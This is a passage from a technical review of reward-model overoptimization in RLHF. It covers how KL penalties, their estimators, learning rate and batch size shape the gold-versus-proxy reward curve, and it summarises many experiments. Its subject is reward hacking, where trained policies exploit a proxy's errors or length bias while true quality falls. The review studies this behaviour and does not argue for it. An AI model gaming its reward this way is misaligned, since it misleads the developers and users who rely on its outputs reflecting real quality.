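Gao and colleagues considered a model in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Noise accounts for a fixed share of the improvement in proxy reward, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. They therefore used noise to interpret α, and attributed β mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

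### What makes gold reward fall

On the theoretical path, as 1/λ increases, the gold reward for a prompt changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and gold reward among the policy's current responses. Gold reward falls when this covariance is negative, meaning that responses with higher proxy reward tend to have lower gold reward. In the Gaussian model, the covariance is the same at every λ.

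A slight bend in the relationship is enough to change this. Let z be a response's proxy reward in standard deviations above the initial average, and suppose that responses with that score have an average gold reward of 0.6z − 0.1z². Shifting the normal distribution as before gives

increase in gold reward = 0.6√(2K) − 0.1(2K) = d(0.85 − 0.2d).

This is the best-of-n formula from the 2022 experiments. Gold reward peaks at 0.9 after 4.5 nats and falls to 0.8 by 8 nats, compared with 2.4 at 8 nats in the straight-line model. Among the initial policy's responses, the correlation between proxy and gold reward is still 0.6, and if gold reward has a variance of 1, the squared term accounts for only 2% of that variance. A developer who checked the proxy on ordinary responses could therefore easily miss the squared term, which causes gold reward to peak and then fall.

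The straight line can also appear when the proxy's error depends on the gold reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if the error and gold reward are jointly normal and gold reward varies more than the error, gold reward still rises without limit as proxy reward does.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for other distributions. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. If gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, then gold reward at the optimum grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

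The counterexample from Kwa and colleagues drops the assumption that the proxy's error is independent of gold reward. Gold reward has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy score equals it except when gold reward is between −1 and 1, where the score includes a random error with standard deviation 2. An extremely high proxy score then almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large error. As the proxy score rises, gold reward approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because among these responses, those with gold rewards near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Their main point still holds, because the gain in gold reward is limited even when proxy reward grows without bound.

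### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the initial policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the initial policy. They construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c.

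Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the share of responses scoring above t rises from one in a billion to 1%. Those responses score 1,500 on average, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the reward rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If scores are Gaussian, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats raises the average proxy reward by only 0.55 standard deviations. If the extreme scores are errors unrelated to quality, gold reward hardly changes, because the policy answers as before at least 99% of the time.

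The error can also cause optimization to lower gold reward. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, worse responses tend to have larger errors, and selecting for high proxy reward drives gold reward to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished cases where further optimization is useless from cases where it is harmful, and linked the difference to the tail of the error.

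Heavy tails also undermine the argument for a single curve. Z(x) becomes infinite for every λ, so no best policy exists. A real model has a finite number of possible responses, so it has an optimum, but a few extreme responses could dominate it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the result would depend on how training proceeds. A run that samples a million responses would probably never draw one with a probability of one in a billion, unless earlier updates had made it more likely. Two training recipes could therefore produce very different policies.

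A different penalty could remove the loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergence, which gives more weight than KL divergence to responses whose probability has risen enormously. One version is the logarithm of the average of π/π_init over the trained policy's responses. In the example above, it rises from 11.5 to 18.4 nats as the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, such penalties kept proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

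Existing reward models may not have this problem. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, and the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and would raise proxy reward by about 0.02. These tests cover only two open reward models and a tiny fraction of possible responses. Still, they make dependence between error and quality a more likely cause of the fall in the 2022 curves than heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues favour that explanation.

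### A ceiling for every algorithm

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on gold reward that holds however a policy is trained. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. For a policy at K nats whose only information about the rewards comes from M comparisons,

increase in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. Ignoring constants and p, the limit grows like √min(log M, K).

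The part with K comes from a general inequality between averages under two distributions. For any positive number t, it gives

increase in gold reward ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). At 8 nats, no recipe can raise gold reward by more than 4σ in this model. The earlier example with a correlation of 0.6 reached 2.4σ. All recipes share this limit, but they can follow quite different curves below it.

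The part with M comes from the limited number of responses in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and on average the policy can't do better than the best of those. With 300,000 comparisons and an invented p of 0.001, the two limits meet at 6.4 nats, where the ceiling is 3.6σ. With ten times as many comparisons, they would meet at 8.7 nats, where the ceiling would be 4.2σ.

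Beyond that point the ceiling is flat, so it doesn't explain why gold reward falls. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the limit is nearly attainable never causes overoptimization. It scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so average proxy and gold reward are equal for every policy. On this account, gold reward falls because a learned proxy gives some unfamiliar responses higher scores than the comparisons justify.

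In their experiments, the peak gold reward rose in line with √log M. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from the initial policy, enough to take best-of-n to 8.0 nats. They then repeated the analysis using exponential reweighting, which weights each response in the pool in proportion to exp(r/λ). The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that √log M explains. In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels were reversed.

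| Proxy size | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², exponential reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Noiseless | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The fit is still good even though the gold rewards weren't quite normally distributed. They were skewed towards low scores for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

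They also describe the pattern as robust across optimization methods, but the two methods are too similar for this to be much evidence about training. Both reweight the same pool of responses using the same proxy scores, and the simulations described earlier suggest that their results should be close at equal KL. The two columns would probably agree even if PPO followed a very different curve. R² here also measures how the peak changes with the amount of data, so it doesn't test the shape of gold reward against KL.

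Neither method trains a policy. Reweighting a pool of 8,192 equally weighted responses can't produce a new response or raise the KL divergence above 9.0 nats (log 8,192). Training can make a policy favour responses that the initial policy would not produce in billions of attempts. The pool almost certainly contains none of these responses, so it provides no data on how the proxy scores them.

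## Does a KL penalty change the curve or only where a run stops?

In theory, λ only selects a point on one fixed curve if training reaches the optimum for that λ. Real runs often stop short of it, so the theory may not apply to them. A penalty could improve the curve itself. Training can increase KL through changes unrelated to the reward, and a penalty discourages those changes, so a penalized run might gain more gold reward per nat of KL.

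### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy of the same size, using several values of the KL penalty coefficient λ. With a penalty, gold reward levelled off earlier in training, but all the runs followed the same curve when gold reward was plotted against KL divergence. They compare the effect to early stopping.

At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward. The penalty probably moved them closer to the theoretical optimum, which has the highest possible proxy reward at each KL divergence. In the Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.6, each extra point of proxy reward would have added 0.6 points of gold reward. In the experiment, the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, which suggests that the penalized policies were mostly exploiting the proxy's errors more efficiently.

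Whether the penalty changed the curve therefore depends on the horizontal axis. Take the invented curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5, and suppose two policies have both reached d = 2, where gold reward is 1.31. The unpenalized policy has a proxy reward of 2.0 and the penalized one 2.3. Their gold rewards coincide when plotted against KL, but the penalized run looks worse when plotted against proxy reward because it has a higher proxy reward for the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues set λ to zero in all their other experiments because the penalty widened this gap between proxy and gold reward.

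They also warn that they saw some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. The comparison is also limited in range. Penalized runs stop early, so they overlap with the unpenalized run mainly at small d, where curves with different values of β are hard to tell apart. For example, if a penalized run settles at d = 2 on the invented curve, raising β by 5% lowers its gold reward by only 0.035. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the penalty doesn't change the early gain than that it doesn't change the later decline.

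Even with λ = 0, PPO discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. Gao and colleagues point out that this also makes the KL divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. This implicit penalty appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why. If PPO had already prevented most of the wasteful changes, an explicit penalty could add little. It might matter more with one update per batch, where PPO's clipping has no effect.

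### Where a penalized run settles

Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d. If proxy reward is c × d, the penalized objective is

cd − λd²,

which is highest at d = c/(2λ). With c = 1, a run with λ = 0.25 settles at d = 2 and a run with λ = 0.1 settles at d = 5. To settle exactly at the gold peak d*, a run needs

λ = c/(2d*).

For the invented curve, which peaks at d = 2.7, the best λ is 0.18.

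The best λ therefore depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every proxy score doubles c and so doubles the best λ, even though the reward model ranks responses the same way. Dividing λ by ten multiplies d at the settling point by ten and KL by a hundred. A short run may end before it settles, in which case λ has little effect on the outcome.

The sweeps in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrate both problems. The sweeps used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. For two small models, the researchers tried λ = 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and kept the value with the highest gold win rate. They lacked the computing power to repeat the sweep for two larger models, so they fixed λ in advance.

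| Model | λ for summarization | How the researchers chose it | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.01 | Sweep | 2,000 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.1 | Sweep | 500 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.005 | Fixed in advance | 2,000 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.01 | Fixed in advance | 500 |

The tenfold difference between the two swept values could come from the policy, the scale of the proxy's scores or the length of training, all of which differed. It doesn't come from the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁶ in every run.

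Even with the chosen λ, Pythia 1B trained past its peak. Its win rate reached 55.8% during training but had fallen to 21.0% by the end, averaged over three seeds. Gold reward peaked at about 100 nats. If λ only determines the stopping point, the sweep may have been too coarse to include a value that stops the run nearer the peak, since the next value was ten times as large. For example, if λ = 0.01 would settle at d = 20, or 400 nats, then λ = 0.1 would settle at d = 2, or 4 nats, where the policy has probably improved little on its initial win rate of 15.7%. Stopping at the peak would then take λ = 0.02, which was not in the sweep.

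The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses whose advantages would change sign if the reward model were slightly different. With the same λ, it ended at a win rate of 60.0%, higher than ordinary Dr. GRPO reached at any point in training. This is a change in the curve, because stopping ordinary Dr. GRPO early could not have matched it.

The same comparison works for a KL penalty, even without KL measurements. If a penalized run ends with a higher gold reward than the unpenalized run ever reached, a better stopping point alone can't explain the difference. If it ends below that peak, the result is inconclusive.

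### Three experiments in which a penalty helped

Several later papers report that a KL penalty improved the final policy. This is consistent with the 2022 result, since stopping a run before it passes the peak also improves the final policy.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's answers with those of the initial policy. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered proxy reward and raised the win rate. They plotted both against the number of training examples, so the graph doesn't show whether the higher λ changed the results at a given distance from the initial policy or only kept the policy closer to it at each stage of training.

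Their other results make this likely. After one pass through the data, ordinary PPO won only 0.37% of comparisons with the initial policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, and its answers were more than twice as long. That run was so far past its peak that almost any restraint would have helped. Capping the proxy reward at 5 had a similar effect to raising λ.

Fu and colleagues offer another explanation, under which the curve itself could change. Very large rewards make it harder for PPO's critic to predict future reward. Its errors make the advantages unstable, so the policy takes overly aggressive steps. If a penalty keeps rewards small enough for the critic to remain accurate, less of the policy's KL divergence might come from badly directed updates. Comparing win rates at the same KL divergence for both values of λ would test this.

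In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) report both the final KL divergence and the win rate. They trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts and used Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to compare its summaries with human ones. They ran PPO against an ordinary proxy and against a pessimistic one, which they made by training the proxy further to give low scores to the winners of best-of-n sampling while still predicting the preferences in the data.

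| Reward model | λ | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 0.05 | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary proxy, the penalty raised the win rate by 33 points, but a single curve can pass through the results with and without it. From the initial policy's win rate of 25.6%, the penalized run gained 14.6 points at d = 3.03 and the unpenalized run lost 18.4 points at d = 13.9. Fitting the reinforcement learning formula to these changes gives α = 9.3 and β = 4.0, with a peak win rate of 40.4% at 13.5 nats (d ≈ 3.7). On that curve, the penalized run stopped just before the peak and the unpenalized run went far beyond it.

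With the pessimistic proxy, the penalty lowered the win rate. The same calculation gives α = 4.8 and β = 1.4 and puts the peak at about 113 nats, almost exactly where the unpenalized run ended. If so, the penalty hurt because it stopped the run too early. Changing the reward model moved the curve, so a λ that suited one curve was too strong for the other.

A formula with two coefficients can always fit two points, so these calculations show only that each reward model could have a fixed curve. The missing measurement is the unpenalized run's win rate as it passed 9.2 nats. A win rate near 40% would mean that the penalty only stopped the run at a good point, while one near 30% would mean that it improved the curve.

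A judge with 1,000 test prompts could detect a difference that large, because its sampling error would be about 2.2 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 4,800 independent prompts and several training runs per setting.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined a KL penalty with several reward models. They trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same comparisons, with different seeds. PPO then optimized either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a term that grows with their disagreement. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion.

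In these experiments, a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately reversed. With no KL penalty, both methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with λ = 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed λ = 0.2 to prevent it, and its final gold reward was much lower than with a weaker penalty.

If λ only sets the stopping point, the single-proxy run with λ = 0.2 must have stopped too early, and a smaller λ should have stopped it nearer the peak. But the single-proxy results are averages over five proxies, whose gold rewards may peak at different distances. If they do, a penalty strong enough to prevent a decline with the worst proxy would stop training too early with the best one.

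If ensembles flatten the curve near its peak, the exact choice of λ would matter less. In a longer test of 10,000 PPO steps with λ = 0.01, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best level. The small penalty may have only slowed the policy's drift, while the ensemble changed the curve. Comparing the same ensemble with and without the penalty at equal KL would separate the two effects.

Coste and colleagues plot gold reward against KL, but for PPO they use an unusual measure of it, half the average squared log-ratio between the two policies. This is close to the KL divergence when the policies differ only slightly. For the earlier policy that always gives a once-in-a-thousand response, the measure is 23.9 when applied to the whole response, while the true KL divergence is 6.9 nats. Applying the measure to each token and adding the results reduces the discrepancy, provided that no token's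 probability has changed much. The paper's curves can be compared with one another, but a stopping point in nats read from them could be badly misleading.

### One name for several penalties

Gao, Coste, Fu and their colleagues included the KL penalty in the reward, while GRPO usually includes it in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that this choice can completely change the penalty's effect.

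They study two estimators of KL from sampled responses, K1 and K3. For each token, with ρ_ref = π_ref/π,

K1 = −log ρ_ref

K3 = ρ_ref − 1 − log ρ_ref.

Summing either estimator over the tokens of a response and averaging over the current policy's responses gives the correct KL divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, so many developers prefer it. But a correct estimate of KL doesn't guarantee a correct gradient.

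Changing the policy changes the average in two ways. It changes the estimate k for each response, and it changes how often the policy gives that response. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

∇KL = average of ∇k + average of k∇log π.

When k is in the loss, the software computes only the first term, because it differentiates k but does not account for the change in how often each response occurs. When k is in the reward, the software computes only the second term, because it treats k as a constant.

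For K1, the first term averages to zero. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average, whatever the value of λ. For K3, neither term is correct by itself. In the loss, K3 gives the gradient of a KL divergence with the two policies swapped, calculated token by token. In the reward, it gives the correct gradient minus that swapped gradient.

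The table shows the difference for the 90/10 policy from earlier, with the 50/50 policy as its reference. The gradient is with respect to the log-odds of the first response, and a positive value means that the penalty pushes the policy back towards 50/50. The correct gradient is 0.198. The last column gives results from Shah and colleagues' experiments training language models.

| Version of the penalty | Average gradient at 90/10 | Training result |
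|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |

In this example, putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference, when a penalty should pull it back. Putting K3 in the loss pushes in the right direction but twice as hard as it should. This error grows as the policy moves away from the reference. At 55/45, K3 in the loss is almost right, but at 99/1 its gradient is 0.49, while the correct value is 0.045.

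Two runs with the same λ can therefore stop at very different distances if one has K1 in the reward and the other has K3 in the loss, so copying λ from a PPO recipe into a GRPO recipe is risky. The two versions could also produce different curves. The swapped divergence penalizes a policy especially heavily for abandoning responses that the reference policy often gives, so policies trained with the two versions could favour quite different responses at the same KL divergence.

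Shah and colleagues tested the four versions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They used RLOO advantages, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and values of λ from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward caused a partial or complete collapse at every λ. K1 in the loss should on average behave like no penalty, but with it Llama was unstable at every λ except 0.1. They suggest that the added noise was responsible.

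K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss, the other stable version. The table gives the average relative improvement, including on physics, chemistry and biology tests that were unlike the training problems.

| Model | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, λ = 0.05 | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

In experiments on Qwen, Shah and colleagues also put the same KL estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy. Doing this with either K1 or K3 worked better than using K3 in the loss alone.

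These are task scores, and the training reward came from checking answers against known solutions. The experiments had no learned proxy to exploit and no separate gold model, so they don't show how the versions affect a proxy–gold reward curve. Checking answers this way also removes much of the reason for a penalty. Among the stable versions, smaller λ generally gave better scores, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training with no penalty worked best. A larger λ could work better with a learned reward model, because moving further from the initial policy can then lower quality.

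A KL penalty can also stabilize training on stale samples. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles with such samples, training was unstable without a penalty. Adding K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilized it with λ of only 0.005, even though neither gives an exactly correct gradient on stale samples. The reward came from a checker, so overoptimization of a learned proxy can't explain the instability. In PPO runs that reuse each batch many times, a penalty might also raise gold reward by preventing failures unrelated to errors in the reward model. Comparing penalized and unpenalized runs at equal KL, once with fresh samples and once with stale ones, would show whether the penalty improves the curve only when samples are stale.

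## How do learning rate and batch size affect the fitted coefficients?

No published study appears to have fitted α and β across a range of learning rates or batch sizes. Gao and colleagues used one set of PPO settings, and Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. One set of experiments on learning rate shows which runs overoptimized but includes no fitted curves. There is even less evidence on batch size, and the argument that it matters rests mostly on theory and on experiments without a learned reward model.

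### A simple model of noisy updates

The following model is an illustration, not an experimental finding. It extends the earlier example of a noisy recipe, which needed more KL to reach the same gold reward.

Each update moves the policy's parameters by the learning rate η times an estimated gradient. Suppose the estimate has a steady part, which always points the same way and accounts for all the change in reward, and a noisy part, which points in a random direction and has no effect on reward. After T updates, the steady parts add up to a displacement proportional to ηT. The noisy parts mostly cancel, so the square of their total displacement is proportional to η²T/B, where B is the number of responses per update. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the displacement. Writing s = ηT for progress gives

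KL = us² + vs(η/B),

where u and v are constants. For equal progress, the KL spent on noise is therefore proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

Suppose a run with a batch size of 256 reaches a certain reward at 10 nats, of which 8 come from the steady part and 2 from noise. With a batch size of 64 and the same learning rate, noise contributes 8 nats, so the run reaches the same reward at 16 nats instead of 10, or d = 4 instead of 3.16. If α is fitted as the slope of a straight line from the origin to this point, it falls by about 21%.

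The earlier example stretched every distance by the same factor. This model doesn't, because the steady part of the KL grows with s² and the noisy part only with s:

| Progress | KL at batch size 256 | KL at batch size 64 | Fall in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 3 nats | 6 nats | 29% |
| As in the example | 10 nats | 16 nats | 21% |
| Twice as much | 36 nats | 48 nats | 13% |
| Ten times as much | 820 nats | 880 nats | 3% |

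Noise would distort early training much more than it would shift a peak at several hundred nats. But if a fit relied on early points, the distortion could still bias α and β and make the predicted peak wrong.

In the 2022 PPO runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. The steady part of the model makes KL grow this way, while noise alone would make it grow linearly. Noise therefore probably accounted for little of the KL over most of those runs.

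### What the model leaves out

The model assumes plain gradient descent, but language model training usually uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) explains that this size is proportional to 1/√B when noise dominates. With a smaller batch, Adam therefore divides by a larger number and takes smaller steps in the steady direction. With this correction, the KL due to noise is proportional to η/√B. Reducing the batch size from 256 to 64 then raises that KL from 2 nats to 4, and α falls by 9% instead of the 21% predicted for plain gradient descent.

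In real training, the steady part of the gradient also changes direction as the policy changes. A long step can overshoot, and later updates may undo noisy moves that lowered the proxy reward. The model also leaves out clipping, which removes part of some updates.

In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) partly test whether steady movement or noise matters more. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using GRPO and Adam with no clipping or KL penalty. Most runs eventually collapsed. Halving the learning rate should quadruple the number of responses a run uses before collapsing if accumulated noise causes the collapse, and double it if steady movement does. The relationship fitted across 21 runs implies an increase of about 1.6 times, which is much closer to the prediction for steady movement.

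Each update in these experiments was still almost all noise. The batches were 60 to 2,000 times smaller than the gradient noise scale, which is roughly the batch size at which signal and noise are equally large in an update. If the signal always pointed in the same direction, its accumulated displacement would exceed that of the noise after 60 to 2,000 updates. Some RLHF runs last only 500 to 2,000 updates, so noise could account for much of their KL. But the reward in *Two Clocks* came from checking answers, so these collapses were not overoptimization of a learned proxy. The noise scale could also be quite different in RLHF.

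Stale samples can add more noise. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few responses came to dominate the updates before KL rose sharply.

### Which settings have to change together

Hilton and colleagues call an algorithm batch size-invariant if adjusting other settings can compensate for a change in batch size. With those adjustments, runs with different batch sizes should behave alike after processing the same number of samples. If they matched exactly, they would have the same KL and gold reward at each point, and therefore the same α and β.

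Ordinary PPO doesn't have this property because it uses the policy that generated the batch both to correct for the difference between that policy and the current one and to limit how fast the policy changes. The clip sets this limit based on how far the current policy has moved from the one that generated the batch. With smaller batches, PPO replaces that older policy after fewer samples, so the current policy has less time to move away from it and the clip limits its changes less.

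Hilton and colleagues separate the two purposes. They still use the policy that generated the batch for the correction, but limit how fast the policy changes with a moving average of recent policies, called the proximal policy. They tested this on 16 video games, using a variant of PPO called phasic policy gradient and reducing the number of games played in parallel from 256 to 1. With all their adjustments, the average normalized final score differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batch sizes. The table shows how much this difference grew when they left out one adjustment.

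| Adjustment when batches are c times smaller | Left out, c = 4 | Left out, c = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide Adam's learning rate by √c | 0.046 | 0.709 |
| Estimate the mean and spread of the advantages from c times as many batches | −0.014 | 0.224 |
| Keep the proximal policy's age constant, measured in samples | 0.020 | 0.041 |

The method also requires making a single pass over each batch and reducing the number of samples per update by the same factor as the number collected between updates of the sampling policy. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate must be divided by c. In the noise model, both learning-rate rules keep the KL caused by noise constant for a given amount of progress.

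Changing only the batch size in the 2022 recipe would therefore change the amount of noise, the size of Adam's steps in the steady direction, and the strength of PPO's implicit penalty, which Gao and colleagues suspected of reducing overoptimization. Any of these changes could shift α or β. To isolate the effect of noise, a researcher would have to hold the step size and the penalty constant.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the square-root rule on language models. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, using batches of 512 to 32,768 responses. For batches of up to 8,192, accuracy was nearly the same after the same number of samples. The two larger sizes needed 60% more samples to reach the target accuracy. In PPO runs on another model, the rule worked for batches of 256 to 2,048 responses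 but not for 4,096. Doubling the GRPO batch without changing the learning rate increased the samples needed by 67%.

These experiments used one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. *Two Clocks* reports that the square-root rule worked less well with eight updates per batch. A batch eight times as large needed 1.4 times as many samples to reach 15% accuracy at the lowest learning rate, and 2.3 times as many at the highest. Clipping also removed a larger share of the update from large batches. The 2022 PPO recipe probably made far more than eight updates per batch, so adjusting its learning rate by the square-root rule would probably not be enough to make runs match.

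Runs with matching accuracy could still have different proxy–gold reward curves. As Li, Wang and colleagues point out, runs can reach similar accuracy by different paths and with different policies, so their KL divergences may differ. Conversely, a run that needs 67% more samples may follow the same curve, only more slowly.

### Learning rate and overoptimization in Pythia models

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on learning rate. It tests whether an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its responses varied, can replace the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün used RLOO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. Each run made about one pass over the prompts, with 64 responses per batch and four passes over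 each batch.

Some runs used a KL penalty with λ = 0.05, and the others used none. Çağatan and Akgün tried entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5.

| Model | Learning rate | With a KL penalty | With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 10⁻⁶ | Stable | Overoptimized |
| Pythia 1B | 10⁻⁷ | Not run | Stable |
| Pythia 2.8B | 10⁻⁶ | Stable | Overoptimized |
| Pythia 2.8B | 10⁻⁷ | Not run | Overoptimized |
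| Pythia 2.8B | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Not run | Overoptimized |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10⁻⁶ | Stable | Overoptimized |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10⁻⁷ | Not run | Stable |

For the smallest and largest models, lowering the learning rate tenfold prevented overoptimization without a KL penalty. The entropy bonus probably wasn't the cause, because Pythia 1B did about as well at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ with the entropy coefficient set to zero, and its win rate rose above that of the initial policy. The entropy bonus increased during training in the runs that overoptimized and shrank in the stable runs. For Pythia 1B at 10⁻⁶, reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it rewarded less varied responses, prevented overoptimization with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. No coefficient produced a stable improvement in Pythia 2.8B.

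The simplest explanation for the effect of learning rate is that a lower rate moves the policy more slowly. In the noise model, both parts of the KL after a fixed number of updates are proportional to η², with or without Adam. If a run at 10⁻⁶ ended at 200 nats, the same number of updates at 10⁻⁷ would reach 2 nats, so the slower run may have ended before its peak. The faster run's win rate at 2 nats would show whether both runs followed the same curve, but Çağatan and Akgün give only one win rate for each run.

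The shape of the KL growth doesn't settle the question either. With the penalty, KL rose at first and then increased slowly. With the entropy bonus, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates in Pythia 1B and 6.9B. Noise alone would produce this pattern at a constant learning rate, but the learning rate decreased linearly in these runs. If the learning rate fell to zero, steady movement alone would also produce nearly linear growth, with KL reaching 19% of its final value after a quarter of the run, 56% after half and 88% after three quarters.

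Pythia 2.8B overoptimized, while the other two models remained stable at similar KL divergences. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be too high for another. Reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't prevent overoptimization in Pythia 2.8B, so large changes in individual token probabilities within a batch were probably not the cause.

Each setting had only one run, however, so the middle-sized model may have done worst by chance. Single runs can mislead, as *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers trained small language models on puzzles, and in one configuration only six of ten runs learned a new skill.

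The lack of runs with a KL penalty at lower learning rates also matters, because either one alone may be enough to stop a run before its peak. The best learning rate can also differ between methods, as it does between a KL penalty and gradient regularization, so comparing methods at a single rate may favour one of them.

### Evidence on batch size

Çağatan and Akgün used the same batch size throughout. The closest thing to a batch-size experiment on overoptimization is in *ODIN* (2024), which studies policies that exploit a reward model's preference for long answers. Its PPO runs collected 32, 64 or 256 responses at a time but always used 32 per update, so the share of stale samples rose from zero to 50% and then 87.5%. Any difference between these runs therefore reflects the age of the samples more than gradient noise.

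The puzzle experiments offer a better design, although they have no learned reward model. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made 910 runs across twelve changes of recipe, including learning rate, optimizer and model size. Across these changes, the expected number of groups containing a successful attempt still predicted which runs would learn the skill, but the number needed varied with the recipe. A study of α and β could likewise test whether one formula fits every recipe and measure how its coefficients change.

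A first test would need only two batch sizes. It could train several policies with 256 responses per update and several with 64, making one update per batch. Half of the smaller-batch runs would keep the original learning rate, and the rest would halve it, as the square-root rule requires. With the values assumed earlier, the Adam version of the noise model predicts that the runs with the halved rate will follow the same curve as the larger-batch runs, and that those with the original rate will have made about 10% less progress at a KL of 10 nats. Measurements would need to start early in training, because the predicted gap shrinks as KL grows.

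## Do PPO, REINFORCE variants, GRPO and DPO trace the same curve?

Sample age has been tested more directly than learning rate or batch size. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, trained PPO on increasingly stale samples and plotted the gold win rate against an estimate of KL. Older samples slowed training but didn't change the curve. The study also compared PPO with RLOO and online DPO, and those curves do seem to differ.

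### Stale samples in PPO

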